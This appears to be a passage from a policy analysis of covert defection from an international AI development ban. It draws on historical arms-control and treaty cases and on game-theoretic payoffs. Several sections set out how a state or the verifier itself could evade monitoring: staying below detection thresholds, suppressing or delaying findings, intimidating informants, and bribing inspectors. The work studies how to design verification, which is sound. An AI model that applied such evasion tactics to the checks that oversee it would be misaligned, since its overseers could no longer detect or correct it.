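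Schelling's argument supports the claim that a few weapons become more valuable when other countries show restraint, but it gives less support to the idea that this value tempts governments to cheat. In his account, governments hide plutonium and rearm because they think their rivals will and fear being left behind. The danger also comes from a crisis that makes governments doubt one another, whereas the covert defector in the AI argument is most tempted when it is sure the others are complying. Schelling does show that a ban could fail even if no government wants to dominate the rest.

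### How hard would it be to cheat?

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part I*, replied that hiding the plutonium is only part of a cheat's problem. A country could cheat on nuclear disarmament in three ways, two of which would probably fail quickly. If it seized declared material from a power station or guarded store, everyone would know at once. If it tried to make new material in secret, he expected inspectors and foreign intelligence services to find out fairly soon. The third way is to keep back some existing material, which only the nine countries with unsafeguarded bomb material could do.

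Bollfrass thinks inspectors would almost certainly catch cheating by most of the nine nuclear-armed states, because their stocks of fissile material are small enough to check. The exceptions are the United States and Russia, which made so much during the Cold War that even thorough checks would leave several hundred bombs' worth in doubt. Either could probably hide enough for several dozen bombs. So these two countries could cheat most easily, partly because their records are the hardest to verify.

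A useful secret stock of plutonium would also take up more room than a refrigerator. A government would have to guard it against thieves and keep a team of specialists who could turn it into weapons in an emergency, and they would need somewhere to practise. Even if the plutonium was undetectable, inspectors could look for guards, fences and people with the right skills gathering in odd places. They could look for similar signs of a secret AI programme, because its chips use electricity and give off heat, and its researchers have to stop publishing or appear to work on something else.

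Bollfrass is less convincing when he says that every covert weapons programme so far has come to light, because nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden. He also mentions South Africa, Israel and Pakistan. The United States and others knew about those countries' programmes, but the world may have done nothing to stop them. These cases are evidence that covert programmes get detected, but not that detection deters them, since deterrence requires a response.

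To reduce the uncertainty about old stocks, he recommends that countries exchange records of their weapons long before they agree to abolish them, an idea from Fetter's (1997) study of how to verify nuclear disarmament. A country with thousands of warheads and no plan to give them up has little reason to hide fifty. Inspectors could then spend years comparing its records with actual warheads and old satellite pictures. A false record would be risky because no country knows what pictures its rivals have kept.

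Governments could do the same with AI chips. During an arms race, a country would gain very little by leaving ten thousand chips off a register, but under a ban those same chips could be worth a great deal. An early register would therefore be more accurate than one compiled after countries had signed a ban. It would have to begin before a ban looked likely, because a government that expected one would already have a reason to leave some chips out.

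### What could a few weapons achieve?

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, also questions how much a cheat would gain. He says Schelling relies too much on the idea that a state with a handful of nuclear weapons could rule a disarmed world. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but Bollfrass follows the writer Ward Wilson in arguing that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when it had surrounded the Confederate armies. A cheat with ten bombs would still face the conventional forces of all the other states, and Bollfrass expects those states to have agreed in advance on a swift response.

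Historians still argue about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did more to make Japan surrender in 1945, so the claim about cities is not settled, but the general point is sound. In the railway example, the value of a for a few weapons may be much smaller than Schelling supposes.

A defector from an AI ban might build on a modest first success faster than a nuclear cheat could add to its arsenal. The nuclear cheat has to build each additional bomb, but a trained model can be copied onto as many suitable chips as its owner has, and it can help design its successor. Chips, factories and armies would still limit what the AI could do, and the compliant states would have far more of all three.

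Bollfrass also expects the politics of a disarmed world to be different, because countries would not have agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons unless relations between the United States and Russia had improved and Europe had a more stable security system. He thinks a stable settlement between the two countries would be enough to prevent the panic Schelling describes, even if they did not become friends.

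The same reasoning applies to governments that sign an AI ban, since they would presumably think that the AI was dangerous or that they could trust the inspectors. But this only describes governments at the time they sign. Jervis points out that leaders who favour the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to it, because new leaders come to power and see new opportunities. A new government would inherit the chips and knowledge that its predecessor kept in good faith, but might not share its predecessor's reasons for restraint.

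### Readiness to rearm as a deterrent

Schelling's essay also contains a possible solution. Former nuclear powers could make clear that they would answer any rearmament by rearming themselves. A government that believed them would expect to gain only a short lead, so it might decide not to start.

Suppose country A needs a months to build a weapon, B needs b months, and B discovers A's programme after d months. (Here a and b are times, not advantages.) If A finishes before B discovers anything, suppose that A reveals the weapon at once. Then

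A's lead = min(d, a) + b − a.

Suppose A secretly breaks a weapons ban and B starts building only when it finds out. If both need 60 months to build the weapon and B discovers A's work after 12, A's lead is 12 months. If both need one month and A keeps its work secret until it has finished, the lead is one month. A's lead can never be longer than the time B needs to build, so B can limit A's gain if B stays ready to build quickly. If B has dismantled everything and needs 60 months, while A has kept a hidden store and needs one, A could be ahead for the full 60.

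*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) gives a real example of this kind of deterrence. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement or any right to inspect each other. Schelling thought they had probably kept to it, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise, partly because each would resume if the other did. The Soviet Union ended the pause openly in 1961, announcing that it would test again, and the United States resumed testing within weeks.

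That episode fits the theory quite well. Readiness to resume testing discouraged secret cheating for almost three years, but it could not make a government want the pause to continue. It also worked in a case where a short lead was tolerable, since three weeks of extra testing would not have decided the Cold War. In Schelling's disarmed world, a three-week lead could be long enough to destroy the other side's laboratories, and readiness to rearm would then give each country a reason to attack first.

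A defector's payoff also depends on how other countries store what they have given up. Wiesner suggested that in the early stages of disarmament, countries might put their surplus weapons in depots under international supervision and take them back if others broke the agreement. The MIRI draft would similarly keep AI chips in monitored facilities. Schelling worried that weapons stored under inspection are easy to attack because everyone knows where they are. If a defector's rivals kept all their chips in a few registered data centres, the defector would know what to sabotage. Spreading the chips over many sites would make it harder for the defector to prevent a response, but would also give inspectors more places to watch.

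Schelling mentions one more response, which he thought "might, just might" work. If the agreement was about to collapse, all sides could rearm together, up to a small agreed number of weapons, with the inspectors still in place. Members of an AI ban could plan a similar joint and limited restart if they caught someone cheating. They would lose some of the safety the ban gave them, but they wouldn't have to guess how far the others meant to go.

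### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Nobody has tried nuclear abolition, so the debate about it rests on imagined cases, but the Biological Weapons Convention is a real example of a ban. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

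Much of the Soviet biological weapons programme operated through Biopreparat, an organisation the government set up within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention and presented as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. At its height in the 1980s, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains.

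The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. By then, the Soviet Union had broken a widely supported ban on a large scale for more than fifteen years.

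Soviet cheating supports the argument about AI only if the Soviet government cheated because other countries had stopped, or at least believed that they had. Ken Alibek, the best-known witness, was Biopreparat's deputy director before he moved to the United States in 1992. He recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the American renunciation and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. He says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found that they were no longer in use.

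The United States may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence used double agents around 1970 to feed Moscow false reports that a secret American programme was continuing, perhaps to make the Soviet Union waste money. If the reports had any effect, they took away the reassurance the convention was supposed to provide.

The Politburo did not necessarily share the staff's beliefs. A government that runs a secret programme also has good reason to tell its scientists that the enemy has one. There were also motives unrelated to the Americans. Soviet biology had fallen far behind under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses, which brought his field money and prestige. He could have done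 this with or without a treaty.

So the programme grew after the ban, but there is little evidence that it grew because others complied. If Alibek's account is typical, the motive was more fear than greed. That is a different problem for a ban. The United States had stopped, but this did not reassure the people it most needed to reassure, because nobody had shown them that it had. Alibek's own change of mind suggests that inspections might have helped.

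### Smallpox after eradication

Smallpox is a closer example of a forbidden weapon becoming more valuable when others show restraint. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease, and it later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The World Health Organization announced in 1980 that smallpox was gone, and countries stopped vaccinating the public.

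A population without immunity is easier to attack. Suppose each person with smallpox would infect five others if nobody were immune. One case would lead to five, then 25, then 125. If vaccination had protected 80% of people, each case would lead to only one more on average, and health workers could contain the outbreak by isolating patients. According to Alibek, Soviet planners treated the end of vaccination as a military opportunity, and the programme set out to improve its smallpox weapon in the 1980s.

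But the Soviet military had already worked on smallpox for decades when vaccination ended. Researchers have linked a 1971 outbreak that killed three people in the port of Aralsk to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. The end of vaccination may have given the programme a new reason to continue, but it cannot explain why the programme began. It also made the weapon more dangerous to the Soviet Union itself, because smallpox spreads from person to person and Soviet civilians were losing their immunity too.

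The other countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox because the disease had gone, not because the convention required it or because they trusted the Soviet Union to keep its promise about weapons. The closest equivalent under an AI ban would be a country that let its defences against AI decline because it thought nobody was building anything dangerous. It could avoid this by continuing to work on computer security and on ways to detect and contain hostile AI, none of which requires training a more capable model. Many governments have since restored some of their defence against smallpox by rebuilding vaccine stocks.

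The Soviet Union held two official positions during this period. It was one of the convention's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. Depositaries keep the original text and receive the documents that states submit when they join, but they have no power to inspect anyone, so the role gave the Soviet Union prestige but little help with cheating. Its position as an official keeper of smallpox virus was more useful. When other laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, the World Health Organization left the virus only in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a former Biopreparat institute in Siberia. The official collection gave the country a legitimate reason to keep the virus and people who knew how to handle it, although the military had its own supply.

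The Soviet programme shows that a large state can hide a very large violation of a treaty that has no inspectors, even while campaigning publicly for the treaty's aims. One case cannot show how often states cheat. This programme is famous because defectors exposed it, and a better-hidden one might still be unknown. The two other depositaries appear to have kept their promise, but compliance attracts much less attention. The case also cannot show what would have happened if the other signatories had been able to visit Biopreparat in 1975.

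### Bans that the major powers largely kept

Several other bans have lasted. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, no state has built a military base or tested a nuclear weapon on the continent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963, and none of them resumed. No state is known to have broken the 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, although American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a weapon that would break it.

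Violations of these bans would be fairly easy to detect. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect, and a base in Antarctica has to receive supplies by sea or air. Since states could not realistically cheat in secret, these bans are little guide to how states behave when they can. States also had limited reason to cheat, because they could still test underground or keep their missiles on land and at sea, and they had little to gain from fortifying Antarctica.

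The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a harder test, because its parties could have hidden what it banned. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, with each side inspecting the other's bases. The treaty held for about two decades. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

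That violation was serious enough to end the treaty, but it did not give Russia a decisive lead. Both countries still had thousands of nuclear weapons that the treaty did not cover, so the United States could take years to argue about the evidence and decide what to do. Wiesner had wanted deterrent forces to provide this kind of safety while inspectors learned their work. Members of an AI ban would also keep their nuclear weapons, which could protect them against a defector as long as the defector's AI could not defeat those weapons.

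## Why might whoever runs the verification system be best placed to defect?

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, each country inspected the other, and neither ran the checks on itself. An AI ban might instead have one state, a few states or an international body check everybody. A verifier that wanted to cheat, or somebody inside it who did, could have four advantages over an ordinary member.

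Whoever runs the verification system would know what it checks. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. An ordinary member would have to guess how large a data centre could escape detection, but the verifier would know and could stay just below the limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, so this knowledge helps less if the forbidden AI needs a great deal of computing power.

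The verifier would receive tips, sensor readings and inspection reports first, and it might suppress the ones about itself. Even delaying them could be enough. At the start of Gan's pause, the least monitoring that deters a cheat has a 32% chance of producing a finding within the 12-month response window. If the verifier could withhold a finding for six months, only findings from the first half of the window would reach the other members in time, and the chance would fall to 17%.

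The verifier would know that no rival was close, because it would have inspected them all. An ordinary defector has to worry that other members are cheating too.

Finally, whoever runs the system might hold hardware, models and experts that are exempt from the ban. It would then not need to buy chips secretly, and it could explain why its buildings used so much electricity and employed so many AI researchers. The Soviet Union's official smallpox collection provided similar cover, and a cartel enforcer can use its spare oil either to punish cheating or to cheat.

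The ban's design determines how many of these advantages the verifier has. A ban can exempt no one, and its members can arrange for every finding to reach all of them at once. The verifier's knowledge is harder to take away, because anyone who runs inspections learns how they work and what they find. Publishing the results would end the verifier's monopoly on this knowledge, but it would also show every other potential cheat that its rivals were complying.

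### What a low chance of discovery is worth

Suppose that the other members have only a 5% chance of catching the verifier in time, well below the 32% that would deter it. With Gan's payoffs, its expected payoff from defecting is

0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 3.2 = 3.09,

compared with 2.5 from complying. The 5% is an assumption, and Gan's model cannot supply a better figure. In his model every finding is truthful and public, so nobody can suppress an alarm.

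If the verifier can suppress half of the findings about itself, the system would need a 64% chance of detecting the verifier's secret programme in time to deter it, twice the usual requirement. If the verifier can suppress more than about 68% of them, even a system that never missed a secret programme would not deter it.

Better detection of everyone else does not change the 3.09. Even if inspectors caught nine out of ten cheats among the other members, the verifier would still face a 5% chance of being caught. It would also be more confident that no one else was cheating. This matters little in the two-country game, where the verifier gains 0.59 by defecting if its rival complies and 0.40 if its rival is secretly building too. It matters more in the ten-state example, where a defector's gain is roughly twice as large if it knows the other nine are complying as it is if it thinks each has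 a 10% chance of cheating.

Better information can also change a government's decision. Suppose hiding a programme reduces the payoff by 0.5 in the two-country game. Defecting would then raise the verifier's payoff by 0.09 if its rival was complying and lower it by 0.10 if its rival was secretly building. A government that thought both cases equally likely would stay in the ban, but a verifier that knew its rival was complying would defect.

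The verifier might also benefit more from the ban than other members do, for example by gaining influence over their AI industries, and so have more to lose. With a 5% chance of discovery, these extra benefits would have to be worth at least 0.59 to deter it from defecting.

### What the AI proposals would give the enforcing body

Under the MIRI draft, companies and other owners keep their chips. The agreement's technical body may test models at its own facilities, but it has no large research programme. Instead, the United States and China get most of the verifier's advantages. Inspectors from both countries must be present to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either country can refuse. Both may interview AI researchers from other countries and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

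The technical body must also pass everything it receives to both governments, including a register of AI chip locations that members update at least every 90 days. If a researcher accidentally discovers a way to build more capable AI, the researcher's government must provide a secure channel for reporting it, and the report goes to the technical body. The two states best able to use the discovery would therefore receive it under a rule meant to contain it.

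Each government sees what the other sees, so neither could easily suppress an alarm about itself. But a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, needs the consensus of the Executive Council. While the United States and China are the Council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its spies and satellites, and would probably take the refusal as evidence of cheating. Smaller countries in the agreement could ask for an inspection but would have no vote on it, and they would see less of the evidence.

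The draft also allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, though they worry that others might see it as unfair. The reduced access would make these facilities an obvious place for a state to hide a banned AI programme.

Some of the enforcement tools could weaken the response to a violation. The draft permits devices that let the Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option for discouraging withdrawal, which they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. A defector with an undeclared cluster could shut down its rival's clusters to stop it from restarting. Getting caught would hardly matter, since the defector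 might still get something close to 3.2.

The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would give any one government less information. Its agency would do the monitoring and keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A majority of the council could order an inspection, so no state could block one alone. The agency's staff would know more than anyone else, but they would have few chips to use.

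A third proposal combines the ban with a monopoly. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training below a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC would have the exempt hardware, the best models and many of the leading experts, possibly all in one building.

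Member governments, not MAGIC, would police the ban. They would require cloud companies to block large training runs and would verify one another's enforcement. This would separate control of the exempt hardware from the monitoring, unless one government had strong influence over both. The obvious concern would be the country hosting MAGIC, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host, such as Singapore.

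*Taking control* (2023), which proposes the same consortium, argues that a global cap on computing power would let MAGIC do its research without a race. A lone defector would also be free of rivals, but the members would give MAGIC this freedom deliberately, so that it could be careful. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin by matching existing AI with designs it can prove safe, and to stop if it cannot. This caution depends on who is in charge. A government or a group of insiders that took over MAGIC would get a working programme with no legal competitors, without having to build anything in secret first.

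The security rules would make such a takeover harder in some ways and easier in others. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet, its research would be compartmentalised, and anyone who leaked its secrets could go to prison, so a model would be difficult to steal. But a scientist who saw only one part of the work might not realise that the project had gone beyond its mandate, and the member governments might not see the research, because MAGIC would vet it before sharing it with them. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They expect this to make security and control harder, but it would give the members several groups of experts who could check one another.

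### The plans of 1946

American officials considered giving one body a monopoly over atomic energy just after the Second World War. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, published a report by a group of advisers chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the group's leading scientist. The advisers did not believe inspectors alone could stop countries from secretly using their own nuclear plants to make bombs. They also doubted able scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen.

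The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. This would simplify detection, because a country found running such a plant would have no innocent explanation. The advisers also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own to fall back on.

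The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted the Authority to have the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives. He argued that it could not tell dangerous work from harmless work unless it knew more than anyone else. This is also a good argument for giving an AI verifier research capacity, because inspectors who do not understand the latest training methods may not recognise them in somebody else's code.

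Baruch also wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them. Under his plan, the United States, which then had about nine atomic bombs, would give them up only when the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

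The Soviet government objected to losing its veto and to letting a foreign body own part of its economy. Gromyko said in 1947 that his country could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would run the Authority. The Soviet Union would also have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs, and a worldwide uranium survey would have taught the Americans a good deal about a country closed to outsiders.

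On 30 December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect. The Soviet objections may have been partly an excuse, since the Soviets were already working on their own bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

The Authority never existed, so nobody can know whether its staff would have been honest. But the dispute shows that distrust of the verifier can prevent a ban even if the verifier would never have cheated. The Soviet government seems to have worried less about the Authority's scientists than about which governments would control them.

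### UN inspections in Iraq

Iraq offers evidence of what a government can do with access to an international inspectorate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed its refusal to cooperate with UNSCOM, as a precedent for using force against a country that breaks an AI ban.

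UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it depended on governments for information, equipment and many of its staff. It began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and evidence about them. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system for about three years to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling the UN. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, such as learning where Saddam Hussein was.

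The Iraq case supports one step of the argument, since a member, the United States, apparently used the verification system for its own ends without the knowledge of the people running it. It was not covert defection, because the United States was not breaking a weapons ban. An AI inspectorate could be more useful to a spy, because its inspectors would see training code and data, and a copied file can be enough to reproduce a method. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility, which would help, but an expert could still remember a good idea.

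The spying also damaged the inspections. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage, and now it had evidence. The inspectors had left before the bombing in December 1998, and none returned until November 2002. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff lent by governments. This gave governments less direct control over the inspectors, but an inspector could still secretly work for one.

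### Soviet whaling

Under the international whaling rules of 1946, governments inspected their own countries' ships. Every factory ship, where crews processed the whales, had to carry at least two inspectors, and the government responsible for the ship appointed and paid them. The Soviet state, which owned its whaling fleet and set its production targets, therefore also employed the people who were supposed to report the fleet's violations.

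Soviet whaling fleets killed protected and undersized whales and sent false figures to the International Whaling Commission. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate that the fleets killed about 534,000 whales between 1948 and 1979 and did not report about 179,000 of them. In the Southern Hemisphere, the fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks but reported about 2,700.

Other countries had some evidence that something was wrong. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of humpbacks in the early 1960s, which the official catches could not easily explain. An observer from another country would have seen the illegal whales on deck. Members of the commission discussed such observers from the 1950s but did not start the scheme until 1972. Soviet and Japanese fleets then carried each other's observers, and most of the large-scale false reporting stopped.

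The whaling case is strong evidence against letting a state inspect itself. It is weak evidence that compliance by others tempts a state to cheat, because several other countries were still hunting whales and the Soviet fleets broke the rules mainly to meet targets set in Moscow. A government under an AI ban would likewise be inspecting itself if other members relied on its own count of its chips. Under the MIRI draft, governments would find the chips on their territory, but foreign inspectors would observe the process and check the results.

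### Could the verifier get away with it?

The inspectors and analysts of a UN-style agency would come from many countries, and most would have no reason to help one government win control of the world, so a secret project involving the whole agency is hard to imagine. But as Iraq suggests, a government may need only a few loyal people in the right posts. They could warn it about inspections or delay a report while the forbidden work went on at home.

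Members would also watch one another outside the formal system. Suppose that inspections have a 20% chance of finding a secret programme in time, and that a rival's spies have an independent 30% chance. An ordinary member faces a combined chance of 44%, which is enough to deter it. A verifier that could keep inspections from finding its own programme would face only the 30%, so it would expect a payoff of 2.54 from cheating and 2.5 from complying. If the spies' chance rose to 32%, that alone would deter the verifier. A verifier that everyone suspected might face more spies than an ordinary member, and could then be the worst placed to cheat.

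A secretariat of lawyers and accountants could not build AI itself, though it might sell what it knew to a state that could. But by Baruch's reasoning, an AI inspectorate would need people who understand frontier research, and there are few of them. Scher and colleagues quote the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a frontier model. By that estimate, an agency that hired 30 of them would employ more than a fifth of the group. It would still need many chips to build AI, so a ban could let it hire experts without giving it the hardware.

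Insiders can also speak out. The MIRI draft forbids retaliation against people who report violations, cancels any contract that would silence them, and offers them asylum. Without such protection, the truth can take a long time to emerge. Many people saw the Soviet whaling fleets' illegal catches, and some scientists kept copies of the true figures, but the world learned of them only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

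Informants may face particular risk if the verifier is the one cheating. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to protect an informant's identity, but also to give both governments everything it receives. An American engineer who reported an American programme would know that the US government would read the report. Even without a name, its details might reveal who wrote it.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a related problem, in which a wrongdoer can threaten to punish anyone who reports the wrongdoing. If the authorities act only when somebody talks, their action reveals that somebody has talked, and the threat may keep everyone silent. The authorities can protect informants by responding less predictably.

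Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has reported a particular site. If inspectors visit only after a report, a visit proves that there is an informant. If they visit 60% of the sites with a report and 20% of those without one, a visit implies only a 25% chance that somebody reported the site, but they leave 40% of the reported sites unvisited. The MIRI draft would make this approach difficult because it allows challenge inspections only on credible information and no more than 20 a year in each country, so a visit would strongly suggest an informant.

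### Who monitors the monitor?

The economist Hurwicz studied this problem in more general terms in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He traces the question to the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband could not keep his wife faithful by putting her under guard, because he could not trust the guards either. Plato had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need guarding. Since each guard in a chain needs another to watch them, Hurwicz suggested arranging the guards in a circle, in which B monitors A, C checks that B is doing so, and A checks C.

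Under an AI ban, the obvious remedies would be divided control and reciprocal inspection. No state would run the whole system, and every state that inspected others would have to admit inspectors it had not chosen.

An inspector may also be lazy, which is easier to fix. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows how a contract can give an inspector a reason to look carefully, even if this takes effort and nobody else can see what the inspector sees. The method is to secretly stage an occasional violation and make the inspector's pay depend on reporting it. Suppose that a proper inspection costs the inspector $1,000 in effort and that one site in 20 contains a planted violation. An inspector who stays at home and reports no violations will miss a planted one 5% of the time, so the penalty for missing it has to be more than $20,000.

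Members of an AI ban could safely test inspectors in this way by hiding a few undeclared chips in a warehouse. But the test works only if someone other than the verifier can plant the chips, which would be hard in a military data centre that the verifier controlled. A fine would also do little to deter a verifier that expected to win control of the future.

Guards may also make deals with the people they guard. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. Under these assumptions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. In Gan's game, a defector loses 2.2 if somebody exposes it in time, so it would pay up to 2.2 for silence. If the inspector's reward for reporting it was worth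 0.5, a bribe of 1 would leave both better off. Real inspectors often have ethical motives, and an inspector enforcing an AI ban might also expect to die if the AI escaped control.

A two-member Executive Council raises the possibility of a deal at the top. In the ten-state example, each state gets 1.06 from the ban. If two of them secretly built the AI together, split the cost and shared control equally, each would get

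0.8 × (1 + 2) − 0.4 = 2.0,

provided the other eight did not find out in time. If the two were also the verifiers, the eight would have to rely on their own spies. The temptation comes from having other states to exclude. In the two-country game, the same deal would leave both worse off, because each already gets 2.5 from the ban.
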